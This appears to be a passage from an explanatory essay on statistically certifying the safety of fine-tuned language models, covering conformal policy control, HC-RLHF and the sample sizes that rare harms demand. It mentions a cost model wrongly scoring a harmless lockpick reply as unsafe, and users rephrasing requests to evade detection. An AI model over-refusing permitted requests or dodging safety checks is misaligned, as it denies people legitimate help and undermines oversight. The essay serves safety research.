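When the method runs over several rounds, the calibration data come from several earlier policies, and computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible ordering of the data. The theorem covers only these exact weights, but the experiments approximate them by treating the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimating the largest weight from samples.

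### Experiments with high tolerances

The paper's medical experiment tests a related method that filters answers without changing the policy. GPT-4o had split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims. The method removed claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold set using calibration data. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept was at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The experiment supports the paper's extension of conformal methods to losses that can rise or fall as the threshold changes, but it does not involve a likelihood ratio between two policies.

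A second experiment used active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to learn from next. The three datasets covered robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and health care use. The policy favoured the examples the model was most uncertain about, but an artificial constraint made many of them off-limits. With α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while the model's prediction error fell. On some datasets the error ended up lower than without the constraint.

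The test closest to language-model training used an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and those that broke the task's rules were infeasible. Prinster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then trained it further with DPO. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept that share near the limit the team set. Limits above 60 per cent produced slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

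In another comparison, on a two-dimensional search problem, the method kept violations well below a 40 per cent limit, while a standard constrained optimiser exceeded the limit at all three settings tested. These results show that the search can meet a stated tolerance, but the tolerances for policies ranged from 20 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Failure rates that high are tolerable when a failure means a wasted design, but not when it means a dangerous response.

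For longer responses, limiting the likelihood ratio can remove nearly everything that training added, a problem that 32-token sequences barely test. Suppose almost everything π writes has a likelihood ratio of at least 22,000, which is typical of a 10-nat divergence. Then π0 writes such responses at most once in 22,000 attempts, and a policy whose ratio never exceeds 10 can write them at most once in 2,200. The constrained policy would be safe, but it would behave almost exactly like π0.

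### Testing the trained model directly

A developer can also test π directly, without using π0 in the statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method fits a reward model to people's judgements of which response is more helpful and a separate cost model to judgements of which is more harmful. It sets aside some prompts for a final test.

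Training maximises the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the cost below a threshold. The estimate is the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for the final test. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the team uses Student's t-test to compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost of its answers. If this limit is within the threshold, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

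By the theorem, the procedure has probability at most δ, which the developer chooses, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. It can return such a model only if the confidence limit is below the true average, and a valid limit is below it with probability at most δ. This holds however the model was trained. The proof assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

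This guarantee limits how often the procedure fails, whereas the one for conformal policy control averages over successes and failures. With δ = 0.1, one run in ten could still return a model over the threshold, and the theorem doesn't limit how far over.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost during training but has no final test. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful in 46 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 29 per cent. It also judged that version more helpful in 55 per cent and less helpful in 30 per cent.

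To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent, which is just enough to support the claim. But every trained model passed the final test, so the experiment included no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one. In another comparison, with one run at each of five cost thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

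HC-RLHF's training reward penalizes KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with a coefficient of 0.1, but the theorem doesn't depend on this penalty. A developer could remove it and keep the same guarantee, although the model might write worse responses or fail the test more often.

### Why rare harms need so much data

Suppose the largest possible loss is 1 and none of the n calibration responses is harmful. Standard conformal control still adds one imaginary harmful response, so the adjusted loss is 1/(n+1) and no tolerance below that can pass. It adds this response because the next response is statistically interchangeable with the calibration ones. If exactly one of the n+1 responses is harmful, it has a 1/(n+1) chance of being the next one, leaving no harm in the calibration data. Certifying a risk of one in a million therefore takes 999,999 harmless calibration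 responses.

Importance weights raise this minimum. When the calibration data contain no harm, the adjusted loss is the largest weight, W, divided by the sum of all the weights, including the imaginary response's. Weights average about 1 under π0, so the adjusted loss is roughly W/(n + W).

| Largest weight W | Lowest risk with 1,000 clean responses | Lowest risk with a million | Clean responses needed for one in a million |
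|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 million |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 billion |
| 22,000 | 96% | 2.2% | 22 billion |

With 1,000 clean responses and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the method allows a maximum weight of about 10. A harm with a base probability of one in 1,000, which the sample could easily have missed, can then rise to 1 per cent. More generally, the method can't certify a harm much rarer than the sample can detect.

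Repeated rounds can reduce the weights, but the limit of 1/(n+1) remains. Once a constrained policy is in use, its responses become calibration data, and they resemble the next policy's responses more closely than π0's do.

Reweighting is most useful when testing π is itself risky, as with an agent that handles money or runs physical experiments. For most chatbots, the developer can test π directly.

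HC-RLHF also needs a very large sample to certify rare harms, and its t-test can fail badly if the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. If the test sample contains no harm, its standard deviation is zero, and the test gives an upper limit of zero. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the sample has 4,000 responses, the number that Chittepu and colleagues held out. The sample will contain no harm 67 per cent of the time, so the limit will be wrong that often, when it should be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The average of such rare losses is far from normally distributed, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold.

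Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. With 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, it adds a margin of 1.7 percentage points to the observed rate, and a margin of one in a million would require more than a trillion responses. If the harm never appears in the sample, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.058 per cent with 4,000 responses and one in a million with 2.3 million.

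### What the numbers leave to judgement

A certificate limits only what the loss measures, so the loss has to measure the right thing. In HC-RLHF, a cost threshold of zero has no fixed meaning because the cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and adding 10 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well. Averaging is also a problem because harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 1 per cent of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is about −0.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero.

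*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cost model reacting to words instead of meaning. A novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the reply as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on direct labels of harm, and it agrees with people about 92 per cent of the time. The remaining error of about 8 per cent is still large compared with a certified risk of 0.1 per cent. If the classifier misses a whole type of harm, more calibration data won't reveal the mistake. The paper's safety guarantee is for the exact optimum of a training objective with a large enough penalty on excess cost, and a real network may not reach that optimum.

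Some harms depend on what would have happened otherwise. Advice harms someone, for example, if it leaves them worse off than no advice would have. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so Jin and Egami's *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) calibrates treatment decisions with observable proxies for harm.

The test prompts also have to match those the model will receive. Reweighting can correct for a change of policy because the developer can compute both policies' probabilities, but nobody knows how much more or less likely each prompt will be in use than in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of test prompts lead to harm 5 per cent of the time and the others never do, so the measured rate of harm is 0.05 per cent. If attackers raise the share of dangerous prompts to 20 per cent, the rate rises to 1 per cent without any change in the model.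 Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, which can weaken their guarantee. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes in the prompts and recalibrating when they occur.

Both methods also depend on a safe fallback. Conformal policy control returns to π0 if no larger cap passes. HC-RLHF counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, even though the developer may then deploy a base model that hasn't passed any test. Prinster and colleagues note that any policy whose risk the user accepts can serve as π0, and that a user who knows little can set α loosely. The method is therefore widely usable, but its certificate is only as strong as the evidence about π0.

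A developer could use one of these results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To rely on a divergence bound, the developer would have to identify the reference model, report its measured rate of harm, and state the divergence over whole responses to realistic prompts.
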